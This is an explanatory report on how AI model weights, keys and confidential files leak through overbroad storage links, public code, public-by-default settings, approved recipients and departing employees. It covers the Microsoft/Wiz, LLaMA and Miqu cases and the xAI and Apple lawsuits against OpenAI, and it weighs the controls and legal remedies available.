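The private data included backups of two employees' workstations, where Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. A workstation backup at an AI laboratory could also contain checkpoints that an engineer had saved for testing and forgotten.

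The first link was due to expire on October 5, 2021. The next day someone changed the expiry date to October 6, 2051. The download had probably stopped working, and a date 30 years away meant nobody would have to fix it again. Wiz does not say how much the first link exposed. The private files were open for almost three years if it was as broad as the renewed link, or for about 20 months if the mistake came with the renewal.

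Wiz, which sells cloud security software, found the link while scanning the internet for badly configured storage and reported it on June 22, 2023. Microsoft canceled it two days later. The repository did not get a new link until July 7, so people who followed the published instructions presumably could not download the models for 13 days.

Microsoft (2023) said that a system that rescans its public repositories had already detected the link, but that the finding was marked as a false positive. The company said it had since fixed the cause of that error.

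The two companies describe the harm differently. Microsoft said the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It described the private data as backups of two former employees' workstation profiles and their messages with colleagues, and did not mention the 38 terabytes or the full-control permission. Wiz emphasized both, noting that an outsider could have deleted or overwritten files. The models were in a format that can run hidden code when loaded, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in one and infected people who downloaded it from a repository they trusted.

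Both descriptions may be accurate, because Microsoft described what its investigation had found and Wiz described what the link allowed. The passwords may have been useless by 2023 if Microsoft closed the two people's accounts when they left. But neither description establishes when they left, and the passwords may still have worked for part of the time the link was open. Neither company reported evidence that anyone other than Wiz had used the link, though Microsoft did not explain how thoroughly it could check. Both companies also had commercial reasons for their emphasis, since Microsoft sells the storage and Wiz sells tools for finding such mistakes.

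Outsiders may find it harder in future to judge for themselves how much data a link exposed. Microsoft has told researchers that using a link to reach other people's data breaks the rules of the program that rewards them for reporting flaws, and that they can report a suspicious link without testing it. Trend Micro, a security company that worked with Microsoft on a similar problem, published this advice. The rule protects the people whose files are in the storage, but researchers who follow it cannot tell how much the link opens, so the public has to rely on the company's account.

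### Keys left in public code

People accidentally publish several kinds of secrets, including signed links and access keys. An access key is a string of characters that a program uses to identify an account to an online service. Developers often keep a key in the same folder as the code that uses it, and then publish the whole folder.

KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that a member of xAI's technical staff had left a key in a public GitHub repository. The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, some of which appeared to have been trained on internal SpaceX and Tesla data. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, had sent the employee an automatic alert on March 2. The key still worked on April 30, 59 days later. The repository disappeared within hours of GitGuardian contacting xAI's security team. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy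 Seralys first publicized the leak.

The key let its holder send questions to the models through xAI's servers but, as far as the report shows, not download the weights, so xAI could end the access by canceling the key. Deleting the repository would not have been enough, because anyone who had already copied the key could keep using it.

For its *Exposure Report*, Wiz searched public code connected with the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. Of those on GitHub, 65% had leaked at least one secret that Wiz confirmed was real. One company, which Wiz does not name, had left a key to its Hugging Face account in a deleted copy of a repository. The key gave access to about 1,000 private models, possibly including the model files themselves. Wiz also found employees' keys that exposed the training data for many of the company's models, but it does not say how long any of the keys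 had been public.

Many of the leaked keys open something much less valuable than a model, so the 65% is not the share of companies that had exposed one. Wiz also searched more thoroughly than an ordinary scan would, checking old versions of code, deleted copies and employees' personal repositories. One company that had leaked a secret had no public repositories of its own and only 14 members on GitHub. Another had 60 public repositories and no leaks that Wiz could find, so a large amount of public code does not make leaks inevitable.

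Links and keys can also leak through prompts to AI services. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports an experiment by HD Moore, a researcher at the security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, he sent AI services nearly two million requests containing fake keys and unique web addresses, then watched to see whether anyone used them. Strangers did, in several cases within hours, and Moore found signs of compromise at three or more companies that host AI models. Someone in China opened one address 24 days after he sent it. An engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a download script should remove the signed link first, although the experiment does not show that all AI services leak prompts.

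### Apps and files that are public by default

Some software gives wide access by default. In November 2026 the security company Claroc published a study of web apps made with Grok Build, an AI coding tool from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). *Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that 35,578 of the 37,571 apps still online (94.7%) opened without a login. Most were harmless, such as games and calculators. Claroc estimated that one in ten contained internal or personal information, and rated about 2% (roughly 700 apps) as serious or critical.

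Employees of SpaceXSI and its social media platform X made at least 24 of the open apps. Cybernews' *Grok's security blind spot exposed users and Musk's company secrets* describes an onboarding plan for a new salesperson, a map of 594 customer accounts and an advertising proposal, marked confidential, to a US federal agency. Claroc reported the problem on November 8 and 9, and SpaceXSI took down its employees' apps but not other users' apps.

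SpaceXSI replied that apps stay private until their creators choose to share them. According to Cornelißen, however, the "Publish" menu in the paid account that Claroc used had "Anyone with the link" already selected. Both statements can be true, since an employee could have clicked "Publish" to show an app to one colleague and opened it to everybody without noticing the setting.

The links were also easier to find than they looked. According to Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, each address contained four random words with up to 38 bits of randomness, or about 275 billion combinations. Finding one working app by random guessing would take some seven million attempts. But the words were part of the site's name, which computers look up in the domain name system, the internet's directory, and some services record these lookups in databases that anyone can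 search. Google's Gemini puts the random part after the site's name, where directory lookups do not reveal it.

Anthropic made a similar mistake with its website in March 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that the system holding the site's content made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Close to 3,000 unpublished files were publicly accessible, including details of an unreleased model. Anthropic secured them after Nolan's magazine, Fortune, told the company about the problem. Anthropic blamed human error and said that the files were early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data. Nolan does not say how long the files were exposed.

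An AI service can also expose its customers' files. In early August 2026, Cybernews researchers found 17.6 million files from 302.ai in Azure storage that anyone could read. 302.ai gives customers access to many companies' chatbots. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* mentions documents about research on language models and others that users had probably uploaded for analysis. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* reports that the storage was closed about a month later. An employee who had uploaded a confidential document there could not have prevented the exposure or checked who had read the document.

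### Deliberate sharing, accidental scope

In most of these cases, someone meant to share or publish something but gave wider access than the task required.

| Case | What the person meant to do | What went wrong | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Let the public download models | The link opened the whole storage account | Wiz |
| xAI key | Probably publish code | The code contained a working key | GitGuardian |
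| Grok Build apps | Publish an app, perhaps for a few people | Anyone with the link could open it | Claroc |
| Anthropic | Store drafts for the website | Nobody changed the public setting | Fortune |

The Microsoft researcher was apparently working on an approved project, so sharing the models was not convenience copying. Microsoft wrote that the researcher "inadvertently" included the signature in the address, but without it the public could not have downloaded anything from a private account. The researcher therefore probably shared the link deliberately and made its scope too broad by accident. Making one broad, long-lasting link was more convenient than setting up separate storage for public files. If the researcher knew that company rules prohibited such links, making one was a knowing violation, but neither company mentions such a rule.

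The Grok Build apps are harder to classify. As with any open link, an employee who knowingly chose the setting against policy made a convenience copy, while one who overlooked the menu made an error. The app's setting is the same in both cases, so an investigator would have to ask the employee or look for messages from the time. Errors cause far more of the breaches in Verizon's data than convenience copying does.

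Employers need different remedies for the two problems. A reminder not to share files would not have helped the Microsoft researcher, whose task was to share them, but software that blocked links to the whole storage account would have.

### What the fixes cost researchers

The most useful fix in the Microsoft case would have been to limit what the link could open. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for files meant for outsiders, so that even a badly made link can't open private ones. The researcher has to request the account, copy the files into it and keep the two versions consistent, which may take a day or two the first time but much less for later projects. A link to a single file is safer still, though a project with 50 files would need 50 links or a script to make them.

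A short expiry time limits how long a mistake can expose data. Microsoft recommends one hour or less. An hour is enough to download a 140 GB checkpoint over an office network but not over a slower home connection, and a 2 TB checkpoint takes longer than that on either. Large downloads usually use many separate requests, so any made after the link expires would fail and the researcher would need another link. Microsoft suggests that programs request new links automatically, but somebody has to build and run the service that issues them.

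Short expiry periods work poorly for links in public projects. If every link had lasted seven days, the Microsoft team would have had to replace the one in its repository about 150 times before Wiz found it. Staff who have to do that will look for a longer-lasting option, as someone apparently did in October 2021. Files meant for everyone can go in public, read-only storage, which needs no secret link.

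Identity-based sharing takes more effort. Microsoft recommends the user delegation SAS. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* explains that this kind of link uses a key obtained through a person's company credentials instead of the storage account's key. Wiz notes that these links last no more than seven days and let the company see who made them. A link can still work for a stranger who finds it. To check who opens a file, the company has to give each collaborator a login, so the researcher may have to wait for an administrator and the collaborator has another account to manage. Scripts on rented machines need their own way to sign in. A laboratory can also limit a link to certain network addresses, which is easy for an office but awkward for someone who travels.

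Canceling a link can disrupt other people's work. According to Microsoft's *Create an account SAS*, an account SAS (an account-wide link) cannot use a stored access policy, a set of rules on the server that lets an administrator cancel links without replacing the key. The only way to cancel an account SAS early is therefore to replace the account's key, which breaks every other link signed with it. A colleague's mistake could cut off a researcher's access in the middle of an experiment. Companies can avoid this by preventing staff from making account-wide links, but they have to change the settings on each storage account or block access to the keys, and old scripts may stop working.

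Scanning for links takes less of a researcher's time than other measures, apart from dealing with false alarms. It works best on public code and may miss a link in a private email or chat. It helps only if somebody acts on the results. Microsoft's scanner found the link, but the company dismissed the finding. GitGuardian's alert to the xAI employee had no visible effect for two months, but its message to the security team got the repository removed the same day. Companies should therefore send every alert to both the employee and the security team. For the researcher, this means little more than an awkward conversation.

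## Model weights leaked by people allowed to have them

Sometimes a developer gives a model's weights to people outside the company, such as academic researchers or early customers, and one of them passes on a copy. This takes no break-in or misconfigured link, because the developer meant the recipient to have the files. The copy works just as well for anyone else who gets it, and the developer cannot disable it.

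Other people then repost the weights, which are small enough for an individual to share. Many use BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which everyone who downloads a file can pass pieces of it on to others. A torrent has no central server for the developer to shut down, so the files stay available as long as somebody keeps sharing them.

### LLaMA, SDXL 0.9 and Miqu

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Under the terms in Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, and Meta would decide case by case. The license allowed only noncommercial use. On March 3, someone posted a torrent of the models on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*.

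Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, has described how the copies spread. While waiting for the slow torrent, he looked through the files that had already arrived and found the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, which still worked. Presser announced this online, and Meta closed the link within two hours. He then uploaded the models to a storage service that does not charge for downloads, and his mirror was ready about 90 minutes later. He assumed thousands of people had used it. All four models came to 235 GB, according to Presser's *llama-dl*, the page for his download script. That is about two bytes for each of their 118 billion weights.

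Meta told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but it stood by its way of sharing models (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). It asked Hugging Face to remove copies of LLaMA and, on March 20, asked GitHub to remove Presser's script. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the company should have known LLaMA would spread widely, given its "seemingly minimal protections". Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

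SDXL 0.9, a preview of Stability AI's image generator, leaked before the finished version came out. In June 2023 Stability AI invited researchers to apply for the weights with an academic email address, and planned a full open release for mid-July. Its research license prohibited recipients from distributing, publishing or hosting the weights or anything derived from them, but the files still appeared on a public Hugging Face page. After Stability AI complained, a Hugging Face staff member who posts as multimodalart said the company would make the page private, and the user who had posted the files deleted them. The complaint thread does not identify who first passed them on. Stability AI released SDXL 1.0 openly on July 26.

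Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user posted the link on 4chan the same day. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that, in most tests, testers found it matched or beat the best model the French company Mistral had published. Some people suspected that Mistral had staged the leak, because it had released a model by torrent before.

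Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" in a post on January 31 that TechBriefly (2024) reproduced. He said the file was a compressed, watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". The company had built it from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers, and finished the main training in September 2023, on the day it released its first public model. The model was therefore about four months old when it leaked. Mensch did not say when the customer had received it or on what terms.

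Mensch suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution" instead of demanding that the site remove the files, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. In the thread, *Might consider attribution*, most users thanked him or joked, and several asked for the uncompressed original. Others said people had already converted the leaked file back to 16 bits per weight, though the original would still be better. One angry user called the model stolen and said nobody was entitled to the rest of it.

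### Sharing, showing off and getting work done

The person who first posted LLaMA was anonymous, so the motive is partly guesswork. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on protecting weights, agreed that one person with access had probably published the files "because they could and wanted to". Mensch's description of the Miqu leaker as "over-enthusiastic" suggests a similar motive, but he was one executive describing another company's employee, and the word made the leak sound harmless.

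Presser, who never had approved access, said he spread LLaMA further partly because he was impatient to try the largest model. When Meta closed the link at about two in the morning, he left his friends at a party because the idea of mirroring the files was "too enticing". He also thought individual hackers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. He seems to have enjoyed the attention, and called the result "very gratifying".

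These motives differ from a convenience copier's, because no one's job requires posting weights on a message board. If the leaker means no harm, Guo and colleagues' term "nonmalicious security violation" fits better than "convenience copying".

The motive also affects how far the copies spread. Someone who wants to share or show off a model wants as many people as possible to have it, and after a day on 4chan the leaker cannot get the copies back, even if they regret it. A convenience copier needs only one copy and has no reason to tell anyone, but that copy can still spread just as widely. If an approved researcher puts the weights on an open server so that a colleague can fetch them before a deadline, one stranger who finds the address can start a torrent.

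### What the controls did

Developers have four main controls when they share a model with outsiders. They can make recipients sign an agreement, ask websites to remove leaked copies, mark each recipient's copy, or keep the weights and let outsiders use the model on the developer's servers.

| Control | LLaMA | SDXL 0.9 | Miqu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | Noncommercial research license | Research license that banned redistribution | Terms not described by Mensch |
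| Takedown notices | Removed some hosted copies, but not the torrent | Removed at least one copy | Mistral left the files up |
| Recipient fingerprint | A personal download link, which the leaker left in the torrent | Not known | A watermark of some kind |
| Hosted access | No hosted alternative at release | Offered alongside the weights | Mistral sold a similar model this way |

An access agreement works only if every recipient keeps to it. If recipients act independently, the chance of at least one leak rises with their number, as it does with the number of copies. In Nevo's example, a company that is 98% confident in each of 50 employees still faces an almost two-thirds chance that at least one of them leaks. There can be far more outside recipients than that, and with 1,000, each would have to be 99.9% reliable to keep the chance at 63%. Cutting the list to 20 equally reliable people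 would reduce it to 2%, so a short list protects the weights far more than a strict contract does. The senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them.

An agreement also has to settle who may publish the model. Stability AI complained to Hugging Face that another company, Runway, had leaked an earlier image model by posting it. A Hugging Face staff member, julien-c, flagged the page but noted that Hugging Face did not know what agreements the two companies had. Stability AI later withdrew its request, and Runway may have had the right to share the file.

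Takedown notices work on websites that cooperate. A Hugging Face employee, osanseviero, posted one on a page that offered LLaMA, and a user soon complained that a linked page was dead. But Meta's request to GitHub came 17 days after the torrent appeared, and it covered only a script and other users' copies of it. Another site kept a copy of the script's page, and the torrent did not depend on GitHub. Notices may still discourage companies from building products on a leaked model. Presser doubted that people would get into trouble for using the download link, but warned that anyone who charged money for access to LLaMA should expect to hear from Meta's lawyers.

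**Recipient fingerprints** are small, secret differences between the copies that a developer hands out. They allow the developer to trace a leaked copy to the recipient. One way to make them is to choose a million of the model's weights and raise or lower each by a tiny amount, in a random pattern that is different for every recipient. If a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones and compares the differences with each pattern. Compression and further training also change the weights, which adds random noise. If each deliberate change has size ε, the noise has standard deviation σ and there are m changes, the correct recipient's pattern will match better than chance by about

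score = ε√m / σ

standard deviations. If the changes are a hundredth the size of the noise and m is a million, the score is 10. Innocent recipients will score close to zero. The mark can therefore survive compression even though no single change is detectable.

Recipients can weaken a fingerprint by combining their copies. If two of them average their weights, each one's score falls to 5, still enough to identify both. If ten do so, each score falls to 1, which an innocent recipient could easily reach by chance. A fingerprint also identifies only the person or organization that received the copy, and they may say that a colleague or a hacker took it. It helps only after the leak, so its main value is to deter people who know about it.

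In the LLaMA case, the weights themselves probably carried no mark identifying who had downloaded them. An engineer told The Verge that he had compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and that they matched. If the match was exact, the copies had no individual differences. Presser thought Meta could still find the leaker by checking the link in the torrent against its list of approved people. The leaker could have avoided that by deleting the file containing the link before posting the rest.

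Mensch may have known from Mistral's watermark that the copy came from an early customer, but his post did not say how he knew. In the thread, one user asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by compressing the model, and another replied that Mistral had given its partners a compressed version. The watermark did not prevent the leak, and it is not clear whether the employee knew about it.

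**Hosted access** is the only one of the four controls that would have kept the weights from recipients. A recipient can still leak an access key, as the xAI employee did, but the developer can cancel it. The senators asked Meta whether it had considered hosted access for LLaMA, or a "sandbox" in which researchers could run the model on Meta's systems.

Hosted access is usually enough for a company testing whether a model writes good summaries. Researchers studying how a model works often need more, because they may have to read the weights, change them or record what happens inside the model as it runs. Meta gave this kind of research as a reason for sharing LLaMA. A sandbox could allow much of it if researchers could run their own code next to the weights and take out only the results. Somebody would have to check those results, since a program that can read the weights can also copy them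 into its output. The developer would have to pay for the computers or charge researchers for them. Some customers also want a model on their own machines so that their data never leaves.

A hosted service does not help prevent leaks if the developer also hands out the weights, as Stability AI did. Researchers who only wanted to make test images could have used the service, and Stability AI could have given the weights only to the few whose work needed them.

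### How much harm the leaks did

People usually defend these leaks by saying the models were soon out of date or openly available anyway, which is a fair description of all three cases. Stability AI had already planned its open release. Meta published Llama 2 four and a half months after the LLaMA leak, and Mensch said Mistral had made good progress since training the model that became Miqu. Nevo did not consider the LLaMA or Miqu leak a major security event, because neither company had treated the weights as something it badly needed to protect.

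LLaMA was also hard to use at first, because it was not a ready-made chatbot and the largest version needed hardware that most people did not own. The Verge quoted the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who found no documented cases of the wave of malicious use that people had predicted for language models, not counting cheating by students and websites full of AI spam. They were writing only days after the leak, so this is weak evidence about what happened later.

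The leaks did some harm. The senators reported that LLaMA would write a message that pretended to be from someone's son and asked for money, which ChatGPT refused to do, and that people had used it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Miqu performed about as well as a model Mistral was charging for, so the leak may have cost the company sales. Stella Biderman, who directs the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that leaks make it harder for people to release things because companies trust researchers less. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all", because most of the public still couldn't get it but any malicious person who looked for it could.

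The small amount of known harm is also unsurprising, since Meta, Stability AI and Mistral shared these weights because they thought the risk was acceptable. The three cases are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a model leaked that a company keeps on its own servers because it fears misuse.

A leaked model loses commercial value when a newer one comes out, but any ability it has to help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers remains. Nevo made this argument about models that people could use "to do something terrible". He added that refusals are no protection, since anyone with the weights can train them away. Even in commercial competition, he thought, stolen weights might put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been.

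The defense is also weaker when nobody yet knows what the model can do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote after the LLaMA leak that each widely distributed model is another roll of the dice, because someone may later discover a dangerous ability in it. A developer that finds such an ability in a hosted model can restrict access the same day, but it can't do this for leaked weights. If the weights leak before safety tests are finished, a plan to release them openly the following month is no reassurance, because the tests might have led the company to cancel the release.

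## Departing employees who keep work files

An employee who changes jobs can take a company's data to a competitor without posting it anywhere. A file taken home for evening work stays on the home computer after the employee resigns and no longer needs it for the job, and the former employee may have forgotten that it exists. The next employer may be a rival that could save months of work by reading it.

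A manager can tell an employee to delete a copied work file, but after the employee resigns, the company can only ask or sue. Some people also copy more files before they leave, for their own use rather than for a work task. They want samples of their work, a list of contacts or a quick backup of a laptop that also holds family photographs.

### Copying in the last weeks of a job

Netskope, which sells cloud security software, analyzed anonymized data on millions of users from January to June 2021. Security Magazine's *New research shows growing risk of data exposure* (2021) reports that, in this data, some departing employees uploaded three times more data than usual to personal cloud apps in their last 30 days. Their own Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive accounts were the most popular destinations. The article does not give the share of departing employees who did this or the amount they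 normally uploaded.

The figure is more than five years old. Netskope collected the data before AI chatbots were widely used and when about 70% of users were working remotely. A threefold rise can also be trivial, since an employee who normally uploads 100 MB a month would reach 300 MB by saving some payslips and photographs. One 140 GB checkpoint would stand out at 1,400 times the normal amount, but a few pages of notes on how the laboratory trains its models would hardly change the total.

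Verizon's 2026 report has no comparable figure, but it notes that managers who compromise data most often do so for financial reasons and intend to benefit at a future employer.

More recent numbers come from Apple's July 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that Apple had reason to believe at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its confidential information when they left for OpenAI. More than 400 former Apple employees had joined OpenAI's hardware business, according to The Straits Times' *‘LOL, I found out I can access the network storage’*, so 11 would be less than 3% of them. These are Apple's accusations about people who went to a single competitor, and Apple may not have found everyone who kept files.

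Employers investigate departing employees most closely when they leave for a rival. These investigations can find copies that are years old, so employers may overestimate how much copying happens in an employee's last few weeks.

### What trade secret law requires

An American employer that discovers such a copy can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), a federal law from 2016. It has to establish three things:

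1. The information is secret, and it is valuable because competitors don't know it and couldn't easily work it out.
2. The employer took reasonable steps to protect it, such as restricting access and having staff sign confidentiality agreements.
3. The defendant misappropriated it, which means acquiring it by improper means, disclosing it or using it. As a rule, the defendant must also have known, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it improperly or was breaking a duty of secrecy.

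The weights of an unreleased model would probably meet the first requirement, since no competitor could arrive at the same numbers independently. Knowledge about training is harder to protect. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article from Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that specializes in such cases, notes that not everything connected with an advanced AI system qualifies as a trade secret, even if the company keeps it confidential.

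Convenience copying can weaken an employer's case on the second requirement. If a laboratory knew that its researchers kept checkpoints in private cloud folders and did nothing, it would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable steps to protect the checkpoints.

Cases about departing staff often fail on the third requirement. An employee who copies files in breach of a confidentiality agreement may already have acquired them improperly, but the company that hires the employee usually hasn't copied anything. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against OpenAI. In her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, she held that a company "acquires" a secret only through active conduct, not by passively receiving it. Otherwise, she reasoned, the law would come dangerously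 close to punishing mere possession, and a company could be liable because a new hire had an old folder at home.

In many places outside California, an employer can argue that a former employee in a similar new job will inevitably use what they know. Tishler (2026) explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* that California rejects this theory because it would work like a ban on joining a competitor, which the state does not allow employers to impose. Many AI companies are based in California, so the difference matters a great deal to them.

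Apple won the 2020 case *Hooked Media Group v. Apple* on the principle that hiring someone who knows a competitor's business is not misappropriation unless the new employer also does something wrongful (Mondaq, 2026). This rule protects what employees remember. Files are different because a former employee can return them.

An employer can also sue the former employee for breach of contract, which may be simpler than a trade secret claim. If someone has signed an agreement to return all company files, keeping them can break the agreement even if none is a trade secret and nobody has used them. Apple has brought contract claims against two former employees alongside trade secret claims.

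### xAI against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Courthouse News reported that eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, and that nearly all of them went to OpenAI. xAI sued one of them, Xuechen Li, accusing him of uploading its entire source code to a personal cloud account. According to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, the court issued a temporary restraining order after finding that xAI was likely to succeed on its trade secret claim against Li. That finding was provisional and came before any trial, so it does not establish that he stole the code.

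The order prohibited Li from taking any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer. As Tishler points out, this made it harder for xAI to argue that OpenAI had used the material, because Li never worked there. The order may still have been more valuable to xAI than a successful lawsuit, if it kept the code away from a competitor.

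xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025. One allegation was that another engineer had sent xAI's source code wirelessly to a personal device shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. Judge Lin thought this was not enough to infer that he had used the code in his new job. She called the argument "a hair's breadth away" from liability for mere possession, according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*. She dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. She also rejected xAI's unfair competition claims because they relied on the same allegations, as Schrager, in *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*, reported.

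xAI's second attempt concentrated on a presentation that Li gave to OpenAI during recruitment. xAI said his slides covered its training methods and checkpoints, and that the first page was marked "confidential material". Judge Lin found an innocent explanation for every step of the argument:

- Li might have used the slides as notes without showing them to anyone. xAI did not claim that he had displayed them, and it did not give the court a copy.
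- The interviewers might have thought "confidential" referred to Li's promise to keep his talks with OpenAI private.
- They might not have been able to tell that the information was a trade secret and not just sensitive.

The judge also rejected the argument that OpenAI had encouraged Li to reveal secrets by asking him to present his past work, since employers routinely ask candidates to do this. In his own case, Li had invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself when asked whether he had shared secrets with OpenAI. Judge Lin wrote that even if a court took Li's silence to mean yes, this would not show what OpenAI knew.

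The judge dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI on June 15, 2026, without permission to amend it again. At this stage a judge mostly assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. The ruling therefore means that xAI's allegations were insufficient, not that a court examined OpenAI's systems and found no wrongdoing.

OpenAI then asked for about $1 million in legal fees, arguing that xAI should never have sued. The judge refused on September 30, concluding that xAI's allegations had fallen short but were not "objectively specious" (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*). xAI has appealed, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

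### Can anyone prove that a rival used the files?

Even if xAI had shown that OpenAI received its code, xAI would still have had to show what OpenAI did with it. In an ordinary case, the use may be visible, such as when a competitor starts calling the first company's customers or releases software with the same unusual bugs.

In *WeRide v. Kun Huang*, a 2019 case over self-driving cars, WeRide could not compare its code with that of a rival set up by its former chief executive. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed the rival's demonstrated abilities within ten weeks of a former employee's last day at WeRide. The rival had put its radar in the same unusual position on the car's roof, and the expert said WeRide's code would work only with the radar there. Beck Reed Riden recounts that the court temporarily restricted the rival on this evidence.

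This reasoning is harder to apply to AI models. Several companies release more capable models every few months, so a sudden improvement is not suspicious in itself. A training method leaves no obvious trace in the finished model. A researcher who has read a competitor's notes may also avoid an experiment that would have failed, which no outsider could detect.

A stolen checkpoint would leave better evidence. If a competitor ran it or trained it further, an expert with both sets of weights could compare them number by number. But the competitor would keep its weights secret too, so the laboratory would first need enough evidence to persuade a court to order access to them.

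### Apple against Chang Liu and OpenAI

On July 10, 2026, Apple sued former iPhone engineer Chang Liu, OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware company io Products, and Tang Tan, a former Apple executive who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple accuses Liu of more than keeping old files. It says he left with a company laptop, found a software bug that still let him into Apple's network storage, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also claims that a friend still at Apple helped him.

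In September, Apple told the court that Liu had downloaded at least 33 files from another Apple storage system after leaving, and had wiped an Apple computer before returning it, according to Moreno (2026). In its original complaint, Apple said he had never returned his laptop, so he may have returned it later, or the wiped computer may be a different one.

Mondaq contrasts Apple's complaint with xAI's. Apple alleges that Liu broke into its systems, and that Tan asked job candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews. It also alleges that OpenAI had a supplier use Apple's own metal-finishing technique. If Apple can prove any of this, OpenAI could not argue that it only received information passively.

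OpenAI denies wrongdoing and has said it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. In August it asked the court to dismiss Apple's trade secret suit, calling it false characterizations and speculation (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Fights To Toss Apple's 'Rotten' Trade Secret Theft Suit*).

On October 13, Judge Edward Davila ordered the defendants to hand over some records quickly and allowed Apple to question three people under oath, along with representatives of OpenAI and io. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) notes that the order did not decide Apple's claims. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that the judge called Apple's concerns about preserving some evidence "well-taken".

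Larson reports in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* that OpenAI voluntarily agreed in October not to use the disputed secrets, after the judge indicated that he was likely to rule against OpenAI on this point. The agreement is not an admission that OpenAI had used them. Apple has said that OpenAI was "ordered" to stop using its information.

On November 30, Apple then asked to expand its case from the 104 alleged trade secrets it listed in August to 481. *Apple Says Ex-VP Stole Files To Build OpenAI Hardware* (Clough, 2026) reports Apple's claim that the records it obtained under the October order revealed them. The total depends partly on how Apple's lawyers divide up the material, so the increase does not mean that the harm is almost five times as great.

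Many of the new claims concern Tan. Apple alleges that he moved tens of thousands of confidential files, and his work email account, from a company MacBook to his personal computer. Engadget's *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets* says the files included mock-ups of possible products, component costs, pricing plans and employees' salaries. Apple also accuses him of obscuring confidentiality markings. Tan left in February 2024, so if the allegation is true, nearly three years passed before Apple described the copies to a court.

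Faisal (2026) reports in *Apple Now Accuses OpenAI of Taking 481 Trade Secrets, Up From 104* that, as of early December, the judge had not decided whether Apple could amend its complaint, and no judge had found that any of the 481 items was a trade secret. Colliander (2026) reports in *Apple* that Apple and OpenAI are due to meet in court in July 2027.

### OpenAI's accusations against Apple

OpenAI has accused Apple of much the same thing. In a filing dated October 14, it alleged that an employee had sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts on June 2, his last day. He had come from Apple and returned there after six months at OpenAI. OpenAI also claims that he presented its product plans to senior Apple managers.

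Apple disputes this. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026) reports that Apple's investigation found no OpenAI files in the storage connected with the man's work. Apple's lawyers also said that the personal phone numbers OpenAI had identified did not match the number he used for work at Apple. The files could still be in his personal accounts even if none reached Apple. In that case OpenAI, like xAI, would need evidence of something Apple itself had done.

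According to Berg (2026), in *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*, OpenAI initially asked for time to investigate. It countersued on November 27. CNN's *OpenAI countersues Apple in ongoing trade secrets fight* reports that OpenAI argues, in part, that Apple encourages employees to keep work files in their personal iCloud and iMessage accounts. When someone leaves for a competitor, Apple allegedly makes them go the same day, before they can separate Apple's files from their own. OpenAI calls this a "trapdoor" that lets Apple accuse former employees of theft.

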